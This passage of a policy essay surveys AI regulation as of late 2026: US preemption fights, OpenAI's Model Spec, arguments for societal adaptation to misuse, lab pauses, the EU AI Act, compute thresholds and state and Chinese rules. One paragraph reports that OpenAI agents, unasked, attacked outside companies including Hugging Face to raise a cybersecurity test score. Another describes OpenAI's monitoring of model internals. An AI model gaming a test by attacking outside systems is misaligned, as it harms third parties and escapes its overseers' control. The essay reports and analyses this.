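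The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the Trump administration has tried to deregulate nationally and, at the same time, to stop states from regulating. Republicans first put preemption of state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. After that failed, they tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Later drafts offered federal duties in exchange for preemption.

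| Date | Attempt | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House bill with a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed the bar by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican language against enforcing state AI laws | Congress has not enacted it |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order against state AI laws | It can't repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft with a three-year bar | Congress has not enacted it |
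| September 2026 | Senate draft that would override state AI laws | Congress has not enacted it |

Trump's executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. But a president can't repeal a state law, and many legislatures continued regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

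The Trump administration has continued to oppose state AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal in July that singled out Colorado's discrimination law, which the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on technology that produces fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

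The June draft is narrower than the original ten-year bar. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Under that wording, states could probably still punish people who use AI to commit fraud. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

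Preemption is hard to reconcile with the best argument for American flexibility. Harcourt and colleagues credit the United States with learning from its states' different laws, and a broad federal override would stop much of that learning. A single federal standard could still be worth the loss if it were strong and Congress kept it current. An override without federal rules would leave only general law, which gives little protection to people harmed by someone they can't find.

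As of December 2026, state AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. Senate Democrats, who will soon hold the majority, are debating how to establish guardrails quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

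### Rules and judgement in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies face the same choice when they decide how their own models should behave. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes the behaviour it wants from its models. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, but kept human oversight of the model and firm boundaries that users can't remove.

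OpenAI explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), arguing that instructions can't cover every situation and that a more capable model needs judgement to handle the rest. The company is also exploring ways to train models on the reasons behind its principles. Coglianese and Crum make much the same case for supervising companies, but in OpenAI's version the company is the supervisor and the model has the discretion.

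A rule against finding flaws in other people's software would block a contractor whom a hospital had hired to find flaws in its software. A model that weighs the circumstances might help him, but an intruder could then lie about his circumstances to get the same help. Lying would be less useful to the intruder if the rule allowed no exceptions.

Judgement is also harder for outsiders to check. If a company forbids its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester can ask for the instructions in a hundred ways and count the failures. To test whether a model minimises harm, the tester must first decide which answer is least harmful, and reasonable people will often disagree. OpenAI's firm boundaries avoid some of this difficulty for the uses they cover. Much of what OpenAI retired concerned style, so the new Model Spec is little evidence that judgement can replace fixed rules against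 serious misuse.

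## The case that guardrails only buy time: adapt society or slow development

Supporters of statutes and of flexible supervision both hope guardrails can keep up with AI. Other people expect guardrails to keep lagging, and they disagree about what to do. Some want society to prepare for criminals with capable AI, while others want developers to improve their models more slowly so that safeguards can catch up.

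### Why dangerous abilities spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for preparation. She accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, and that one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the usual remedy of indefinitely keeping models with these capabilities away from criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

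Toner's main reason is that training the world's best model gets more expensive over time, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few huge data centres, but one that wants to stop a specific ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice hack the grid, has to watch more people every year. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

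*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. It also reports that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took.

Toner would concentrate on using the adaptation buffer well, but she would also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and modestly delaying their spread. She approves of companies keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents lag behind, but objects to plans that only work if the delay lasts forever.

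Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, add an argument about freedom in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026). They write that governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and would need more control each time training became cheaper. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

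### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can be the main defense against misuse, however fast developers improve them. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, uses the example of phishing, where a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing the phishing ones.

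The same applies to propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found misleading but true stories contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A campaign could use a model that never stated a falsehood to summarise accurate news stories, then present them in a misleading context.

They conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They think red teams should give early warning of what attackers will be able to do, rather than test whether a model can be misused, since any model can be. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer may prefer not to look for dangerous abilities. If it found that its model was good for hacking and had no way to prevent that use, it would have to either hold the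 model back or admit to releasing it anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so a model should refuse to make them. With intimate images of adults, the model can't know whether the person consented, but they think refusing all such requests is a reasonable tradeoff, since few people lose much by it. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

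O'Keefe's position seems right, and the exceptions suggest that a model's refusal makes sense when few honest people need the answer, as with instructions for a nerve agent. Refusal makes much less sense for the flaw in the hospital's scheduling program, which the maintainer needs to find. Account monitoring can also recover some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is far easier than judging each request as it arrives, though it often catches misuse only afterwards.

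### Defences outside the model

To help find such defences, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and further damage follows. Most guardrails act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the other three, by making misuse harder or riskier ("avoidance"), stopping it from succeeding ("defence"), or limiting the damage ("remedy").

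In the hospital example, the threat of prosecution might deter the intruder. If it didn't, a repaired program might keep him out, and if he got in anyway, the hospital could restore its records from a backup. None of these measures depends on whether he used a model or which one he used.

The table sorts measures that Toner, Bernardi and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
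|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a hospital or power grid | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | AI tools that find and repair flaws; rewards for people who report them | Backup power; practice in restarting systems |
| Biological attack | Screening of DNA orders; tracking of dangerous materials | Vaccines that work against many strains | Early detection; stockpiled protective equipment; rapid vaccine production |
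| Faked election material | Criminal penalties; checks that accounts belong to people | Records of where an image came from; public warnings | Impartial investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |

DNA screening shows why a defence outside the model can be efficient. Some laboratories order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This stops some would-be attackers, however they learned what to order. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives defenders another chance to intervene. In 2024 they also said that the relevant information was already on the internet. That now seems to understate the risk from AI models. Toner quotes OpenAI's 2025 assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological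 threats.

### Harms that arrive before the defences

Adaptation fails if the attacks come first. With software, the delay is often in installing repairs. A supplier with a good model might repair a hospital's scheduling program in a day, but the hospital still has to test the new version and find a time to take the system down. Publishing the repair can put slow customers in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. Faster patching therefore requires automatic updates where they are safe, and staff and money elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences.

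Some biological defences take much longer than others. Governments could require DNA screening fairly soon, but a universal flu vaccine is still a research project. Hardly any defence is fast enough against a fake intimate image, because the victim is humiliated as soon as other people see it, before any takedown or conviction.

Sometimes there may be no buffer. Toner worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then learn of the danger at the same time as criminals. She also says that if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances."

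She replies that preparation is still more likely to work than trying to restrict access to AI abilities. Many of the measures also help against threats that nobody has predicted. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a kind of attack it has never seen. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access relies on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break it and leave an unprepared society exposed.

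They also point to the history of automated tools, which for years have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they ended up mainly helping defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. The transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. This precedent is encouraging about finding flaws but less so about attacks, because people usually had to turn the flaws those tools found into intrusions, and AI agents can now do that too.

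Adaptation also needs a government that can organise it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for getting agencies, legislators and local institutions to work together, and that its record on resilience is poor. Much of the cost would also fall on people who don't profit from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers morally owe a share of it, but say there is no legal way to make them pay.

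### Slowing down so that safeguards can catch up

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the company might have to slow development to give society time to "harden" against new AI abilities.

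OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while it did smaller tests. Besides the Hugging Face incident, the company had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pause development at that level. The company had never before paused any development over safety. In this case, a rule written years ahead of the danger seems to have worked as intended.

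OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the most urgent kind of alert. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But the pause was brief, and by December an Astra model was among the strongest available to the public.

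The following month, Amodei (2026) made a broader case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly as OpenAI's had, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

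He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, so he believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as intended) would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's.
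- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

### Anthropic's delay and its release pause

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. In one, it delayed training a future model, and in another, it held back models nearer to release. Some news reports treated these two steps as one.

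Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights from theft. Theft would also make misuse easier, since a thief could run the model without Anthropic's filters. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

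Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were, Amodei wrote, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Models already on sale stayed available.

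For limiting misuse, the release pause is probably more useful than a training delay. A training delay postpones both the day defenders learn what a model can do and the day criminals can use it, so it may not lengthen the time between the two. When a company holds back a finished model, defenders can study it, and even use it, before the public can. The pause also suggests that a company can choose to delay a release until its safeguards are ready. But Anthropic wrote the standard, did the measuring and will decide when its classifiers have passed.

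### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks Anthropic's training delay will achieve very little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimate that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Research at Anthropic continues during the delay. Lifland adds that the estimate is probably slightly low.

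Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods. Amodei proposes a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

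| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

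The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one group's forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that his estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. The figures also depend on companies applying the waits throughout the coming period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Even so, Gould and Bostock have good reason to conclude that the proposals would not yield the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants.

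In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI industry to a car doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the November essay.

Amodei answers that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two-to-three-day figure may also understate what a short delay can achieve, because it measures only when capabilities arrive. The delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its weights much harder to steal. But outsiders have little way of knowing how much Anthropic gives up by pausing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just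 finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

### Who should set the pace

Embedded evaluators could answer that reader's question, but Karpf doubts they would be independent. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators paid like Anthropic's staff would depend on the same funders as the company, and that worse-paid ones would soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud.

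This is a strong objection to evaluators whom a company can send away, and Amodei has partly conceded it. His November essay calls for a law requiring every frontier company to admit them. It also says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Publicly, then, Anthropic and OpenAI both agree with much of Karpf's case, though each wants a say in the details.

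Competition is harder to deal with. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, since each loses ground if it slows alone. Amodei is again counting on his "race to the top", and Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that stays in front to set an example also gives the others a reason to race. Investors, at least, weren't alarmed by the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

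A law could bind all the American companies at once. Toner's argument about falling costs doesn't count against such a law, because she says it doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier, where training needs vast numbers of advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan would still ask for strong justification. They are wary of measures that restrict companies before any harm has occurred, and of officials who bypass the normal legislative process to impose them.

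An American law would not bind China. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and he rejects stopping AI development entirely, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

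## Do laws go out of date faster than they can be revised?

A slowdown would help legislators only if their problem is a lack of time, so it matters how quickly AI laws go out of date. The European Union's AI Act is the obvious test because it is long and detailed, it took more than three years to pass, and the EU has already amended it. California, New York, Illinois and China have all made AI rules faster.

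### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

Most of the dates below appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with a chapter on general-purpose models |
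| 1 August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| July 2025 | The code of practice for general-purpose models appears |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the act |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, and enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models begins |
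| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual deepfakes apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses apply (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems would have had light duties or none. This approach suited the AI of the time, when a company usually trained a system for one job.

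It did not suit language models. A company that sells a coding assistant intends it for programmers, and writing code isn't on the high-risk list. Under the 2021 text, the company would have had no duty to check whether the assistant could help an intruder find the flaw in the hospital's scheduling program. But a small firm that built a recruitment tool on the same model would have been responsible for a system it hadn't trained and couldn't inspect.

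EU governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed and started discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, but their joint position of December 2022 left most of the details for the Commission to settle later. ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and the final act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also document their models, except for free and open-source ones that aren't among the most capable. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

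The slow procedure was arguably an advantage here. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the law would have contained almost nothing about language models, and the EU would have had to reopen it as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

The code of practice adds detail to the chapter's general duties. Independent experts drafted it, and it came out only weeks before the duties began to apply. It lists four dangers that developers of the most capable models should assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Under the act, the EU's AI Office must encourage revisions to the code, which don't require amending the act itself.

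The code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU formally recognises. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it is obeying the law. The European Parliament's researchers report that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not even asked for standards on general-purpose models.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission presented it in November 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment took effect six days before the first high-risk rules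 were due to apply. It leaves most of the AI Act in place, although the University of Exeter's press release on the "rigidity trap" says the EU replaced the Act.

The EU's amendment to its AI Act postpones the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. These reasons have little to do with new technology. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. They published the first one, on how AI providers should manage quality, in October 2026.

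A company trying to comply in August 2026 would therefore have had to guess what was enough. That is a serious failure, but a different one from the pacing problem. Nobody can tell yet whether the high-risk rules will suit the AI of 2027, because they will first apply six and a half years after they were proposed.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. If a company has sold a single unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption probably matters less for generative AI than for machinery, since AI companies change their products often, but it gives them a reason to describe each change as minor.

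Other parts of the amendment make compliance easier. Companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized can now file the simplified documentation that the act already allowed smaller ones to use. Machinery moves under its own sector's law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", but they must still take measures to support it. The EU found that the original duty suited some companies badly and burdened the smaller ones.

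Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She is right about the high-risk rules, whose main requirements survive almost intact. Supporters of those requirements would say the postponement was meant to keep them.

The amendment also made the act stricter, in this case because of technology. The original list of bans did not include AI systems that make sexual images of children or fake intimate images of real people without their consent. By 2026 "nudification" apps were in wide use. The Commission did not propose a ban on such systems, but the Parliament and the governments added one during the negotiations.

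The new ban covers a system if its maker intends it to produce such images, or if it foreseeably and repeatably produces them without much technical modification and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The amendment mentions data cleaning, refusal training and filters as possible measures but prescribes none of them. The test is whether the measures match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. A filter that passes this test in 2026 could therefore fail it in 2028 without any change in the law.

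Harcourt and her co-authors argue that the EU finds it harder to adjust its rules than to repeal them. The ban on nudification apps is evidence against that, since it was in force just over a year after a proposal that didn't include it. But the ban was unusually easy to add, because hardly anyone defends these apps and the amendment was already going through the Parliament for other reasons.

### Which provisions lasted

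The act originally assumed that a system's danger depends on its intended use. That assumption aged worst of any part of the act and was out of date before the act passed. The list of bans was incomplete within two years. The timetable for high-risk systems failed because it depended on standards that other people had not yet written.

Provisions that name a harm or a general duty have done better. The ban on social scoring and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine needed no rewriting when models improved. The duty to mark AI-generated content also survived, though the amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks of any kind, so the duty covers AI agents that can break into computer networks, even though such agents hardly existed when negotiators wrote it. This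 gives some support to Coglianese and Crum's preference for duties to manage risk. But enforcement began only in August 2026, so these duties have barely been tested.

### Compute thresholds

The act sets stricter duties for models capable enough to pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The threshold in Californian law is ten times as high, at 10<sup>26</sup>.

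For an ordinary language model, the number of calculations is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Predicting each token takes about two calculations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, an open-weight release from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

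6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

So the same model is nearly four times over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

Legislators chose the number of calculations used in training as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computing have usually been more capable, and because the number is convenient. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. Two engineers with the same records will get about the same figure, whereas they would rarely agree as closely on how dangerous a model is. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies from the rules. In December 2023, 10<sup>25</sup> calculations was roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

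The proxy gets worse with time, for three main reasons.

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they halve it every year, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in December 2023 could be matched with about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in December 2026, an eighth of the threshold.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for. The act's preamble counts the calculations used to make synthetic training data, so a company can't easily hide its own large model behind a small one. But a company that distills a rival's model doesn't know how much computing the rival used. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

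The count excludes extra computing done when a model is used. A model that fails to find the flaw in the hospital's program in one attempt may find it if given ten hours to try a thousand approaches.

A fixed threshold therefore misses cheap models that can do what only frontier models could do in 2023, and it covers a growing number of expensive models that are no longer at the frontier. Covering those expensive models wastes effort, but missing the cheap ones is worse for preventing misuse, because a criminal doesn't need the best model.

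The EU's threshold is better protected against going out of date than California's. Under the AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using other evidence such as its abilities and number of users. In California's SB 53, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations isn't a frontier model under that law, however capable it is.

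The European Commission can also change the number without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it do so by a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts itself. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them opposes the renewal.

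The Commission appears not to have used its power to change the figure. The 2026 amendment also left it unchanged, although it revised dozens of other provisions. The Commission may reasonably think that a new number is less urgent because it can designate individual models. Officials may also hesitate because a higher figure would release some companies from their duties and a lower one would bring in others.

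The American figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above that size and the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its reporting rule. The federal threshold lasted 15 months and ended because the government changed, long before better algorithms could have made it useless.

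### Faster laws in three American states

California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, legislators added most of its present duties that summer, and it has been in force since January 2026. The whole effort took nearly two years, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a stricter predecessor that the governor vetoed in 2024.

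SB 53 was quick to write partly because it leaves so much to the companies. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and it may not punish employees who report serious risks. Because the statute doesn't specify which tests to run, a company can add a better test to its framework without waiting for the legislature, but it isn't required to do so.

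The compute threshold is harder to change. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make the changes.

New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect 22 months later, on 1 January 2027. Bargaining after the legislature passed it took up much of that time. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator administers the law and can issue regulations, so New York can change details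 more quickly than California can.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027, about five months after the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The delay gives auditors time to learn a job that few people can do now. Audits can't update the statute, but legislators can learn from them each year whether companies are following their frameworks. California and New York won't learn this from published documents alone.

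Each state could borrow from the previous state's law. New York cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. So although each law is hard to amend, the laws as a group improved within a year, much as Harcourt et al. would predict.

### China's rules

China's rules have mostly come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which can issue them without a vote in the legislature. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning content that algorithms generate or alter, were drafted in January 2022 and took effect in January 2023. They require providers to label synthetic content that could mislead people, and to verify users' identities.

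The regulator issued the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats this as a striking case of a rule overtaken by technology. Chinese officials then wrote new measures on "generative AI", the term others had started using. They published a draft in April 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

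The new measures apply to services offered to the public. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, stop illegal content when they find it, and undergo a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. Officials softened the draft considerably in those four months. For example, they exempted research and internal company use and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

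The first rules missed much of what people worried about after ChatGPT, as Neuillé says, but calling them "obsolete" goes too far. The deep synthesis provisions already covered generated text, and the 2023 measures require providers to follow them when labelling images and video. The term "deep synthesis" became less common and the provisions' scope proved too narrow, but the labelling duty remained. More detailed labelling rules took effect in September 2025, about a year after the regulator published a draft.

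China's speed comes with drawbacks that democracies would be reluctant to accept. The same agency writes, interprets and enforces the rules, and its rules for chatbots require content to reflect "core socialist values". Companies and the public can comment on a draft, but they have little recourse if the agency ignores them.

| Rule | Time from proposal to force | How its details can change |
|---|---|---|
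| EU AI Act | 39 months, with many duties later | The Commission can change the compute threshold; most other changes need the Parliament and governments |
| EU's 2026 amendment | 8 months | As above |
| California's SB 53 | 12 months | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | The legislature, or regulations from a state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | About 5 months from signature | The legislature |
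| China's deep synthesis provisions | 11 months | The regulator |
| China's generative AI measures | 4 months | The regulator |

A regulator with a suitable older law can act as quickly as China did. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release, under EU privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. As with the FCC and robocalls, the older law worked because it already covered something the new product did. But privacy law gave the Italian authority no power over whether ChatGPT could help someone write malicious code.

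### Counting the doublings

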